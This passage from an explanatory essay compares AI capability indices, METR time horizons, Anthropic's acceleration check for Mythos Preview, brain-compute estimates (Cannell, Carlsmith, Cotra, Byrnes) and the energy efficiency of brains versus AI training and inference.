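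On a chart, the index climbs in a fairly straight line while time horizons grow exponentially. Lewis shows that most of this contrast comes from the choice of axis. The share of METR's tasks that models complete has also risen in fairly straight lines. Because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over successive doublings of length, each extra 6 percentage points roughly doubles the horizon. If a model that completes 50 percent of the tasks has a horizon of one hour, the horizon would be two hours at 56 percent, four at 62 percent, and eight at 68 percent.

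Index and horizon can therefore be converted into each other. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation to some of METR's models and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

This gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The horizon doubles with every 0.19 units, or about 5 index points, as Epoch AI also found when it launched the index. Combined with the average slope for compute, the formula implies that training with ten times the compute and the same recipe makes the horizon about four times as long. This estimate relies on two fits to small samples, and the multiple ranges from 2.8 to 5.5 across the three families.

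Capability could be proportional to the time horizon in hours or to its logarithm. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had 719. If capability were proportional to hours, that one update would have added more than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd and suggests that the exponential trend reflects facts about people more than about AI. The time a person needs grows exponentially as tasks get harder, and a more able person needs a constant fraction of the time a less able one does. On this view, a task's length depends on who does it. For example, on tasks from METR's own codebase, its staff were about ten times faster than the people it hired.

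There is only weak evidence so far that a model that handles tasks twice as long is about twice as useful, though one could argue for this on the grounds that employers pay for labour by the hour. According to Lewis, horizons rose from about one hour to five during 2025 and 2026, while software developers in METR's studies went from being about 20 percent slower with AI to about 20 percent faster, with many caveats.

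### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for changes of pace by fitting two straight lines to the capability of the leading models over time and letting a program choose where the lines meet. They meet in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. Time horizons also began growing faster at around the same time, doubling every four months instead of every seven.

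The test is not very reliable. On simulated data with a constant rate of progress, it found an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. The 1.95-fold change also falls just short of the twofold change that Ho and colleagues required for a detection. Still, the two measures seem to support each other, and developers had a new method that could explain the change, since the first reasoning models appeared later in 2024.

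Another explanation, offered by Lewis, is that new benchmarks may have tilted the whole scale towards reasoning models. As these models arrived, researchers published a wave of benchmarks, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. In the fitted index, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on large values. This is consistent with a tilted scale, but Lewis grants that it doesn't settle the matter. The new benchmarks may be better at separating models, in which case the joint fit has handled them correctly. Older benchmarks might also appear to have shallow slopes because most models in the data score close to the maximum on them.

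A different index shows how much the choice of tests can matter. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes three versions of an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis published within about a week in September 2026. In the first version, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra 66 to 61. Four days later, after the company added tests and dropped one on which models scored near the maximum, the lead was 57 to 55. After two more additions, the models were tied at 53.

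Epoch AI has several reasons to think that the trend is real. The fit uses no dates or compute figures, yet its capability estimates rise fairly steadily over time. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the index a hundred times, the median pace was 0.54 units a year, with 95 percent of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. They also found that models' capability estimates were only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which AI companies report results than on benchmarks the companies ignore. That difference is about a fifth of a year's progress and was not statistically significant.

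These checks are good evidence that no single benchmark drives the result and that companies aren't just training for the tests they advertise. They are weaker evidence about whether the score tilts towards reasoning, because if most recent benchmarks favour reasoning, most random samples of them will too. The comparison between reported and ignored benchmarks included only those from 2024 or later, so it can't show whether earlier benchmarks measured something different.

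Lewis says Epoch AI also compared the index with three other measures. Time horizons and an index built only from maths benchmarks also showed the acceleration, but WeirdML, a single benchmark, did not. Lewis replies that the first two may share the flaw. All but one of the maths benchmarks date from 2024 or later, and the older one has a slope 30 to 40 percent lower than the rest.

METR's tasks come largely from two collections, one of very short software actions and one of longer projects. The share of tasks that models complete rises faster once it reaches about 25 percent. At that point models can complete the short actions, and further gains come from the projects. Projects should separate models more sharply because they require many steps in a row to succeed. If each of ten steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole project succeeds about 35 percent of the time. If each step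 succeeds 95 percent of the time, the project succeeds about 60 percent of the time. Steady progress on single steps would therefore look faster once the remaining tasks were projects.

Fitting one curve to both collections can lower a model's time horizon when its results improve. If all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks are changed to successes, its time horizon falls by about a quarter, because the extra successes make the curve steeper and it then crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length.

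Progress probably did accelerate somewhat. Epoch AI separately estimated that o1's improvement on science questions was equivalent to using nine times the pretraining compute. With the average slope, that would correspond to 0.37 units, or about eight months of progress at the usual pace. But a single jump gives no reason to think that progress stayed twice as fast afterwards.

### Anthropic's measurement for Mythos Preview

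In April 2026 Anthropic used the same approach to check whether its own progress was speeding up. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to selected partners because of the model's hacking skills, introduces an in-house version of the index. This version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its values can't be compared directly with the public ones. METR later used it to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

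Anthropic fitted one line to its leading models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It used each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn as the breakpoint, and the ratios were between 1.86 and 4.3.

The range is wide partly because only models that advanced the frontier count, so each line has few points. Most benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score has large error bars. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable choice could make the model look stronger or weaker. When it removed groups of benchmarks and models to test the result, the trend bent upward each time, but by widely varying amounts. Anthropic could not say whether later models would continue the faster trend.

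Anthropic's policy set a threshold at AI systems doubling the pace of progress, which is within the measured range. The company still concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, for reasons that don't depend on the index. Staff attributed the gains they could identify to human research done without much help from AI. Any AI help reflected in the slope up to Mythos Preview must also have come from earlier models. Employees reported that the new model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, because research also needs compute. When the company followed up early reports of major discoveries by the model, it found that the contributions were smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought.

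The first of these reasons is the most important and the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic kept the details of the research secret. The company treats the index mainly as a way to rule out acceleration. A steady slope would be good evidence that AI was not speeding up research, but a bend is only a reason to investigate the cause.

Even if the slope were measured perfectly, a doubling would not show that effective compute was growing twice as fast in orders of magnitude, although Ajeya Cotra's calculation assumes that it would. If a new recipe raised k from 0.12 to 0.20, each further tenfold increase in compute would add 1.67 times as many index points as before. Much of a bend could therefore come from a change in how much capability a given increase in compute adds.

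### Two models with the same score

Models with equal scores can differ considerably in their strengths and in their cost per task. TRT Haber reports that when GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, Fable did better on knowledge work and scientific computing, while Astra did better on command-line programming and workflow automation. Astra cost $3.26 per task on average, compared with $7.63 for Fable.

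Two models with the same ECI score could still differ in a similar way. Suppose they score 65 and 82 percent on tasks from one profession. If those tasks formed a benchmark with a slope of 1, the scores alone would put the models 0.9 units apart, which is more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier. With a slope of 2, the gap would still be about ten months.

The index also leaves out any ability that its benchmarks don't test. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even benchmarks designed to measure economic value consist mostly of well-defined, self-contained tasks. They expect scores on such benchmarks to rise along with real usefulness, but don't think high scores would show that AI can do a whole job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a more direct test, in which AI agents attempt three tasks that people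 have done at Epoch AI.

How large a lead looks also depends on how a test awards points. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with partial credit on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step assignments. On legal assignments where one serious factual error brings the score to zero, Astra passed more than twice as often.

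## Estimating human and animal brains in units of compute

A raven can't take the tests behind a capability index, so placing it on the same scale as GPT-5 requires estimating how many operations its brain performs and treating the total as training compute. The total usually covers the period from birth to maturity and is called lifetime training compute.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed the boldest version of this idea in 2022. He argues that the intelligence of the best brains and the best artificial networks is proportional to

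P = C × T

where C is the number of operations a network performs in each cycle and T is the number of cycles it spends learning. Taken literally, the formula makes a person 500 times as intelligent as a raven. Cannell tests only the order in which it ranks them.

### From synapses to 10²⁵ operations

Neurons signal to each other in brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which pass through junctions called synapses. A human brain has more than 10¹⁴ synapses, and the average neuron spikes about once a second, so synapses handle roughly 10¹⁴ signals a second. Cannell equates this to 10¹⁶ computer operations a second, because an artificial network does a multiplication for every connection at every step, even when the incoming signal is zero. A synapse could carry up to about 100 signals a second, so each one counts as 100 operations a second, whether or not signals arrive.

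By the age of 30 a person has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so P is 10¹⁶ × 10⁹ = 10²⁵. A honey bee has about 10⁹ synapses and matures in about 10⁶ seconds, or ten days or so. At 100 cycles a second, that gives 10⁹ × 100 × 10⁶ = 10¹⁷. Cannell did this for eight brains or parts of brains and set them beside nine AI systems. Some of the rows are:

| System | Operations |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ |
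| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet (image classifier) | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| AlphaGo (Go player) | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| VPT (Minecraft player) | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |
| Ethereum mining, 2018 to 2022 | 5 × 10²⁸ |

The human row depends heavily on the factor of 100 for idle synapses. If we count only the signals that arrive, the human lifetime total falls to 10²³, a third of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

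### How well the table supports the formula

Cannell uses only seventeen examples and ranks their intelligence by his own judgement. He places VPT, which learned Minecraft largely from videos of people playing it, between a cat and a raven, because crafting diamond tools takes a long chain of steps. An organiser of a Minecraft competition for AI replied that VPT was well below a cat and might have memorised common human strategies instead of learning to plan. No existing test could settle their disagreement.

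Cannell's better comparisons match a network with the part of the brain that does the same job. He estimates about 10²¹ operations for both a monkey's visual cortex and CLIP, a vision network from OpenAI, and he rates CLIP somewhat higher. GPT-3 is within about a factor of three of his estimate for the human language areas. Brain-imaging studies have also found that language models and these areas process words in similar ways. This is decent evidence that compute and performance go together within one skill, but we can infer little from it about whole animals.

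The whole brains in the table hardly test the formula, because counting neurons puts them in the same order. Animals with large brains that mature quickly are more informative. By Cannell's figures, the long-finned pilot whale has about 2.5 times as many neurons in its cerebral cortex as a human and matures about 50 percent faster. If its synapse count scales with its neuron count, its P is about 1.6 times the human value. Cannell replies that the open ocean offers less to learn from, and that humans can learn from earlier generations through language. Both points are sensible, but they concern what a brain learns from, which C × T leaves out.

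The formula also misranks some AI models. According to estimates quoted in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the earlier GPT-4.5 took more than 10²⁶, so the formula ranks GPT-4.5 higher, although it was the weaker model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that companies had turned to reasoning training, which for a time brought similar gains with far less compute.

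Ethereum, the last row, is a cryptocurrency. Until September 2022 its network relied on mining, in which computers race to solve arbitrary numerical puzzles. Over about five years the miners used 5,000 times the human total and produced no intelligence. Cannell included the row himself, with zeros for model size and data. His formula covers only systems that use their compute to learn, and learn efficiently, so P is at most a limit on intelligence. He argues that it is usually the limit that matters, because evolution weeds out brains that waste energy, and markets do the same to AI systems that waste money.

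The formula also ignores the work evolution did before an animal was born. Cannell concedes that in the smallest brains this far exceeds anything the animal learns, but he gives three reasons to leave it out. Evolution learns far more slowly than neurons do, it already adjusts lifespans to suit the balance between the two kinds of learning, and a genome can store only as much as a tiny brain. The human genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, a little less than Cannell's figure for a honey bee's brain. The last reason is weaker than it looks. The genome's size limits how much evolution could pass on, but finding the same design again could still take a great deal of computation, just as a short password can take a very long search to find.

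### After training runs passed 10²⁵ FLOP

Cannell combined the formula with the growth of training compute to predict when AI would match each animal. He expected AI to reach the level of honey bees between 2012 and 2016, ravens between 2016 and 2024, and humans between 2026 and 2032. He gave a 75 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, by 2032.

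Developers passed the human figure early in this schedule. They have trained leading models on more than 10²⁵ FLOP since at least GPT-4 in March 2023, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026, or 130 human lifetimes by Cannell's count. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimated how many runs of that size one site could complete in a month. At about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, 20 runs would use as much compute as 40 human lifetimes.

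Cannell didn't expect the first run at 10²⁵ to produce a human-level system. In his forecast, the chance of success is near zero below the human range, which is about an order of magnitude wide, and rises as projects pass it. He also expected hardware to catch up with the brain first and software a little later. The period he named has only just begun, so his dates may still turn out right. But in November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of the six models Epoch had tried on its own staff's tasks met the standard it expects of employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's capability index.

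Training compute passed Cannell's threshold of 10²⁵ in 2023, so if human-level AI does arrive on his schedule, better software will have determined the date. The threshold has held up well as a lower limit, since no system trained on less has come close to the full range of human abilities, but a limit of 10²⁶ would have held up equally well.

### Carlsmith's range for the brain

Cannell's figure of 10¹⁶ operations a second is one of many estimates. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He wanted to estimate how many FLOP a second would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a person can, given the right software. His companion summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), describes four methods for making this estimate.

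The method Carlsmith trusts most counts the brain's signals. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second, synapses transmit 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. The simplest model of a signal's effect on the next neuron needs one FLOP, and 100 FLOP allow for a more complicated model, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. Modelling whether each of the 10¹¹ neurons fires adds a similar amount. Carlsmith assumes that learning fits within this range, but he considers it a major source of uncertainty. He expects the brain's other signals, including slow-spreading chemicals and signals from non-neuronal cells called glia, to add little, since most are slower or less precise.

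A second method estimates the compute needed to imitate one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole. One image classifier uses 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP a second. Suppose matching human accuracy would take 100 times as much, or 10¹², and the task occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex, which has 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. The task then uses between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain, so the whole brain needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. Carlsmith admits he largely made up the factor of 100 and the 1 percent. When he starts from the retina, his estimates range from 10¹² to 10²⁰, depending on how much he assumes the retina does and how he scales it up.

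The third method derives a ceiling of about 10²¹ from the brain's energy use and the laws of physics. The fourth, which Carlsmith didn't check closely, compares how fast brains and computers move information. One comparison suggests 10¹⁴ or less, and another suggests up to 3 × 10¹⁷.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough for the task, and he gives less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. He avoids calling either number the brain's equivalent in FLOP. He compares the problem to replacing a steel bridge with a brick one. An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equal to. Knowing how much compute is enough may be sufficient for a forecaster, but a scale that compares brains with machines requires an equivalent, and Carlsmith found problems with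 every definition of it that he considered.

### Cotra's anchors, from one lifetime to all of evolution

Ajeya Cotra used Carlsmith's work in a 2020 draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, to forecast AI that would transform the world. She took several biological quantities as guesses at the training compute such a system would need. The smallest is the lifetime anchor, which Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, explains in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 30 years performs about 10²⁴ operations. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000 to get 10²⁷, because she expected computers to learn less efficiently than brains.

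That factor of 1,000 converts brain operations into effective compute. No one can measure it by training both systems, as researchers do with two AI methods, so Cotra had to argue from analogies. As David Schneider-Joseph points out in a comment quoted in *Open Thread 422*, these included comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, regardless of how good learning algorithms were at the time.

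Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent and put more on anchors that treat the brain as a very large neural network:

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

A network the size of a brain runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and needs about 10¹⁵ training examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes about 10³⁰ FLOP. If the network has to act for 15 minutes before it gets feedback, training takes about 10³³ FLOP, and if it has to act for 12 days, about 10³⁶. These totals are close to the report's central figures for short, medium and long tasks.

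The highest estimate is the evolution anchor, which counts the operations of every animal brain in our evolutionary past and comes to more than 10⁴⁰. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that over 90 percent of this total comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose brain activity has no bearing on how humans evolved. The figure still works as an upper limit, since including irrelevant operations only raises it. But Cotra also included it in a weighted average of plausible requirements, where it doesn't belong.

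The estimate for a human being is therefore 10²⁴, 10²⁷, 10³³ or more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP, depending on what counts as training and how it is converted to FLOP. More precise neuroscience could narrow Carlsmith's range, but it would not settle which comparison is right.

### Why the forecast came out late

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives the report's results as a median date of about 2050 and a 15 percent chance by 2036. Most forecasters now expect AGI sooner. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander blames the report's assumed growth rates more than its anchors for the difference. Cotra assumed effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but according to Epoch AI's figures it grew 10.7-fold.

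Cotra assumed that algorithms improve by 30 percent a year, while Epoch AI's figure is 200 percent, or threefold. This difference accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, but she assumed a slower rate than theirs because she expected progress to be harder on a broad goal than on a narrow benchmark. She said she had researched this input least. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into an updated version of the model by Tom Davidson, it gave a date of 2030.

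Alexander adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one would barely change the forecast date. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* answers that a method that produces absurd extremes gives no reason to trust the middle. Alexander has the better argument about the date, but the critic has the better argument about the anchors, since a forecast can be insensitive to the anchors even if all of them are wrong.

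The lifetime anchor at least allows a rough check. If algorithms improved threefold a year, its 2020 requirement of 10²⁷ FLOP would have fallen 243-fold by 2025, to about 4 × 10²⁴. Training Grok 4 took more than 100 times that much compute, and the model did not transform the world. Either Cotra's central figure was too low for the methods developers use, or a single multiplier can't describe the difference between those methods and the brain's.

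### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes argues for the second possibility. For the sake of argument, he assumes that human intelligence comes from an undiscovered learning algorithm that differs fundamentally from today's neural networks. There is then no reason to expect the two to share a scaling law, so we can't infer how much data a brain-like system would need from how much current models need. Cotra had doubted the lifetime anchor partly because several companies could already afford 10²⁴ FLOP and none had built such a system. Byrnes replies that they couldn't have built one because nobody had discovered the algorithm.

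He would also put Cotra's factor of 1,000 well below 1. Carlsmith's numbers are already for a computer imitating neurons, so a further penalty for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice. Programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly, without imitating neurons. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes illustrates this with a games console from 1990. A perfect imitation of it needed a PC with about 1,000 times the console's clock speed, while imitations good enough to play the same games ran on PCs with about 8 times its clock speed.

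On this basis Byrnes estimates that 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is more than enough to run a human-level system, and gives a 75 percent chance that one gaming PC from 2023 could run one. He takes the low end of Carlsmith's assumptions, one FLOP per signal, and would reduce the result by perhaps another factor of 100, though he says he offers no justification for that number. His biggest worry is that researchers will miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute-force computation.

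Byrnes's memory estimate shows how easily such figures change. He first wrote that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, but raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised some 9,000 books. Cannell, who thinks memory is the real constraint, expects training to take about 1,000 graphics chips.

Byrnes also notes that humans and AI systems differ greatly in how much compute training takes relative to use. Raising a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as many brain operations as a year of the engineer's work. For AI, Holden Karnofsky has put the corresponding ratio at several hundred million. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second performs about 3 × 10²² operations in a year, or about 6 × 10²³ in 20 years. An AI system that ran at the same speed and had a ratio of 300 million would need about 10³¹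 FLOP of training. It would use the same inference compute as the brain but more than ten million times as much training compute.

One explanation is that a brain as large as ours would ideally learn for millions of years, but early humans died long before that. Byrnes thinks this is at most part of the answer, and that brains and language models learn differently. If he is right, the multiplier between them changes with scale, as it did between LSTMs and transformers. If today's methods level off below some human ability, no amount of compute used with them would match that ability.

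### What the uncertainty does to a human equivalent

Even if we set the multiplier aside and count only a brain's own operations over 10⁹ seconds, the comparison with AI models varies enormously:

| Brain operations a second | Lifetime total | GPT-3, in lifetimes | Largest 2026 models, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 30 | 130,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 0.3 | 1,300 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10²⁵ | 0.03 | 130 |
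| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.003 | 13 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.0000003 | 0.0013 |

The first four rows are within the range Carlsmith finds plausible, and the last is the figure he thinks is unlikely to be too low. Applying Cotra's factor would divide every entry in the last two columns by 1,000, and applying Byrnes's correction would raise them.

Comparisons between animals are more reliable than comparisons with AI models. An error in the number of FLOP per signal changes the estimates for a raven and a person by the same factor, so the 500-fold ratio between them doesn't change, but both estimates shift relative to GPT-3.

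Forecast dates are also less sensitive to the estimate of human lifetime compute. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continues, raising the human estimate from 10²² to 10²⁶ delays the forecast date by less than six years. But the same change reduces the estimate of GPT-3's training compute from 30 human lifetimes to less than a hundredth of one.

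## Energy use in brains and machines

Estimates of a brain's operations span many orders of magnitude, but its energy use is fairly well known. An adult human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the whole body uses at rest. (Cannell uses 10 watts in his calculations.) Computers also need energy for every operation, so energy looks like a promising common unit for brains and machines. Arguments about it often confuse four ratios:

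| Ratio | What improves it |
|---|---|
| Operations per joule | More efficient chips |
| Ability per operation | Better algorithms and training data |
| Ability per joule | Any of the above |
| Ability per dollar | Any of the above, or cheaper chips, buildings and electricity |

A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second. The ratios are related:

ability per joule = ability per operation × operations per joule

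ability per dollar = ability per operation × operations per dollar

*Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Using Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a 20-watt brain performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, about 36 times as many. But his plausible range for the brain runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, so the brain could be between a third and 3,600 times as efficient as the H100. These figures don't measure ability, since an H100 has the same rating whether it runs a leading language model or a weather simulation.

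### Cannell's two budgets

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell proposes that something like this formula limits a system's total intelligence, I:

I = min(I/FLOP × FLOP/J × J, I/FLOP × FLOP/$ × $)

The first product is the ability the available energy can support, the second is the ability the available money can buy, and the smaller of the two is the limit.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. The training used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which works out to 4.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule and 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. At these rates, a company with the same $490 million and a gigawatt of power for a whole year would have enough energy for 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP but only enough money for 5 × 10²⁶. It would need about 28 times as much money to use all that energy.

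Ability per FLOP appears in both products, so it can be taken outside the brackets:

I = I/FLOP × min(FLOP the energy allows, FLOP the money allows)

Written this way, the formula is effective compute under an energy limit, since energy affects ability only by limiting the number of operations. The formula also holds ability per FLOP constant, although scaling laws imply that each further FLOP adds less ability than the one before.

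Cannell defines intelligence independently of compute, as the mutual information between the actions an agent could take now and the future states of the world it could observe. This is roughly how much the agent's choices determine what happens. Mutual information has a true zero, when an agent's actions make no difference, so this would be a ratio scale. But it would be very hard to measure for a person or a language model, and it would depend on the agent's powers as well as its mind, so the same person would score lower in prison than when free.

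### Energy for learning

A brain that runs at 20 watts for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, uses 2 × 10¹⁰ joules, which is about 5.6 megawatt-hours. Training Grok 4 used about 56,000 times as much energy.

Epoch AI built its estimate from 246 million hours of H100 use at a maximum of 700 watts per chip. It multiplied by 2.03 for other equipment such as network switches and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, then assumed that the average draw was three quarters of the maximum. The number of chip-hours is the least certain input, because xAI's public statements about it are vague.

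The factor of 56,000 is the product of two ratios. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, Grok 4's training took 500 times as many operations as the brain, and each operation took about 110 times as much energy. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, the ratios become 50 and 1,100. The product stays the same because the estimate of brain operations cancels out. This is an advantage of energy over FLOP, since we can compare a brain's energy use with a computer's without first deciding how many operations to count for each synapse.

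The comparison is still very sensitive to what we count on the human side:

| Energy counted for one person over 10⁹ seconds | Total | People equal to Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, at 20 watts | 5.6 MWh | 56,000 |
| Whole body, at 100 watts | 28 MWh | 11,000 |
| Average share of US energy use | 2,600 MWh | 120 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's figure for national energy consumption and includes heating, transport and industry. It treats fuel and electricity alike. Counting the fuel that power stations burn to make Grok 4's electricity would double or triple the 120.

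The machine side of the comparison is incomplete too. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that AI companies use many times more compute on experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models than on a final training run. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers, the final run used less than a quarter of research and development compute.

A trained model can also serve many people at once. If Grok 4 had 56,000 users, its training energy per user would equal the energy one brain uses in 32 years. With a billion users, about as many as ChatGPT had in June 2026, it would be 310 watt-hours per user, less than a brain uses in a day. Energy per user reflects the model's economics rather than its intelligence, because adding users doesn't make the model more capable.

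### Energy for a task

The brain's advantage largely disappears when a model is being used. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours on a 100-word prompt, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Brookings reports newer measurements of 0.24 to 0.3 watt-hours for a median text query, compared with a 2024 estimate of 2.9 watt-hours. Part of that drop may come from better measurement. According to Brainpool AI's blog, the 0.24 figure matches one that Google disclosed for its Gemini model. The blog also gives a much rougher range of 4 to 40 watt-hours for answers with extended reasoning.

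None of these sources timed people on the same prompts, but we can convert the figures into time. At 20 watts, a brain uses 0.24 watt-hours in 43 seconds and 0.6 in 108 seconds. If a person needs ten minutes to write an equally good answer, their brain uses 3.3 watt-hours, several times as much as the chatbot uses. If they need only half a minute, their brain uses less. When the chatbot's answer takes 40 watt-hours, the brain uses less energy if the person finishes within two hours.

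To include learning, we can spread its energy over all the tasks:

energy per task = energy for learning / number of tasks + energy to do the task

A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 30 years could do 360,000 ten-minute tasks. Spread over those tasks, the 5.6 megawatt-hours used for learning add about 15 watt-hours to each, for a total of 19. A model that took 310 gigawatt-hours to train and uses 0.24 watt-hours per answer averages the same 19 watt-hours, including training, after about 17 billion answers, or 17 for each of a billion users. After that, its average energy per task is lower than the person's.

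This assumes that the answers are equally good and that nobody has to check them or ask again. The estimate also covers only short written answers. Ostrovsky notes that agents such as Claude Code, which work through long assignments, use substantially more energy than chatbots. Ability per joule therefore varies with the task and with how many times the model does it, even for one person and one model.

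### The Landauer limit

The dispute over physical limits began with a question about how fast AI could improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity, thinks an AI could redesign itself to be far more capable than people. If the brain wastes nearly all its energy, there is a lot of room for a better design. Cannell thinks the brain is already efficient, so he expects much less room for improvement.

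Both sides appeal to the Landauer limit, the least energy that a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.02 electronvolts (eV). Erasure requires a minimum amount of energy because it reduces the number of states the computer can be in, and the laws of thermodynamics require an offsetting increase in the number of states available to the surroundings. If a computer adds two n-bit numbers, keeps the sum and discards the originals, it erases about n bits.

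Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit at its temperature. He points out that neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of membrane before they can fire again.

Cannell replies with a calculation. If synapses handle 10¹⁴ signals a second on 10 watts, each signal takes 10⁻¹³ joules, or about 620,000 eV. Cutting that by a factor of half a million would leave about 1 eV. In Cannell's view, 1 eV is roughly what one reliable switch needs, whereas a synapse does something closer to multiplying two numbers. The estimates per signal are very far apart:

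| Case | Energy |
|---|---|
| Brain, as Cannell estimates it | 620,000 eV |
| Cannell's minimum for an analogue 8-bit multiplication | 6,000 eV |
| Upper bound on the Landauer cost of a digital 8-bit multiplication | 0.32 eV |

The brain's energy use is within a factor of 100 of Cannell's minimum, or a factor of 10 if the brain handles 10¹⁵ signals a second. *Brain Efficiency* adds about 1 watt for sending signals along the brain's wiring, and concludes that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for its size. The brain uses about two million times as much energy as the Landauer limit, so Yudkowsky's figure is reasonable for that kind of limit.

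The lowest figure comes from *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil's reply to Cannell. Cannell assumes that a computer loses all the energy it uses to represent a bit, and that a reliable bit needs a lot of energy. DaemonicSigil answers that physics allows the computer to recover most of that energy, however reliable the bit is. DaemonicSigil adds that physics doesn't require multiplication to be analogue or set a minimum energy for moving a bit, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

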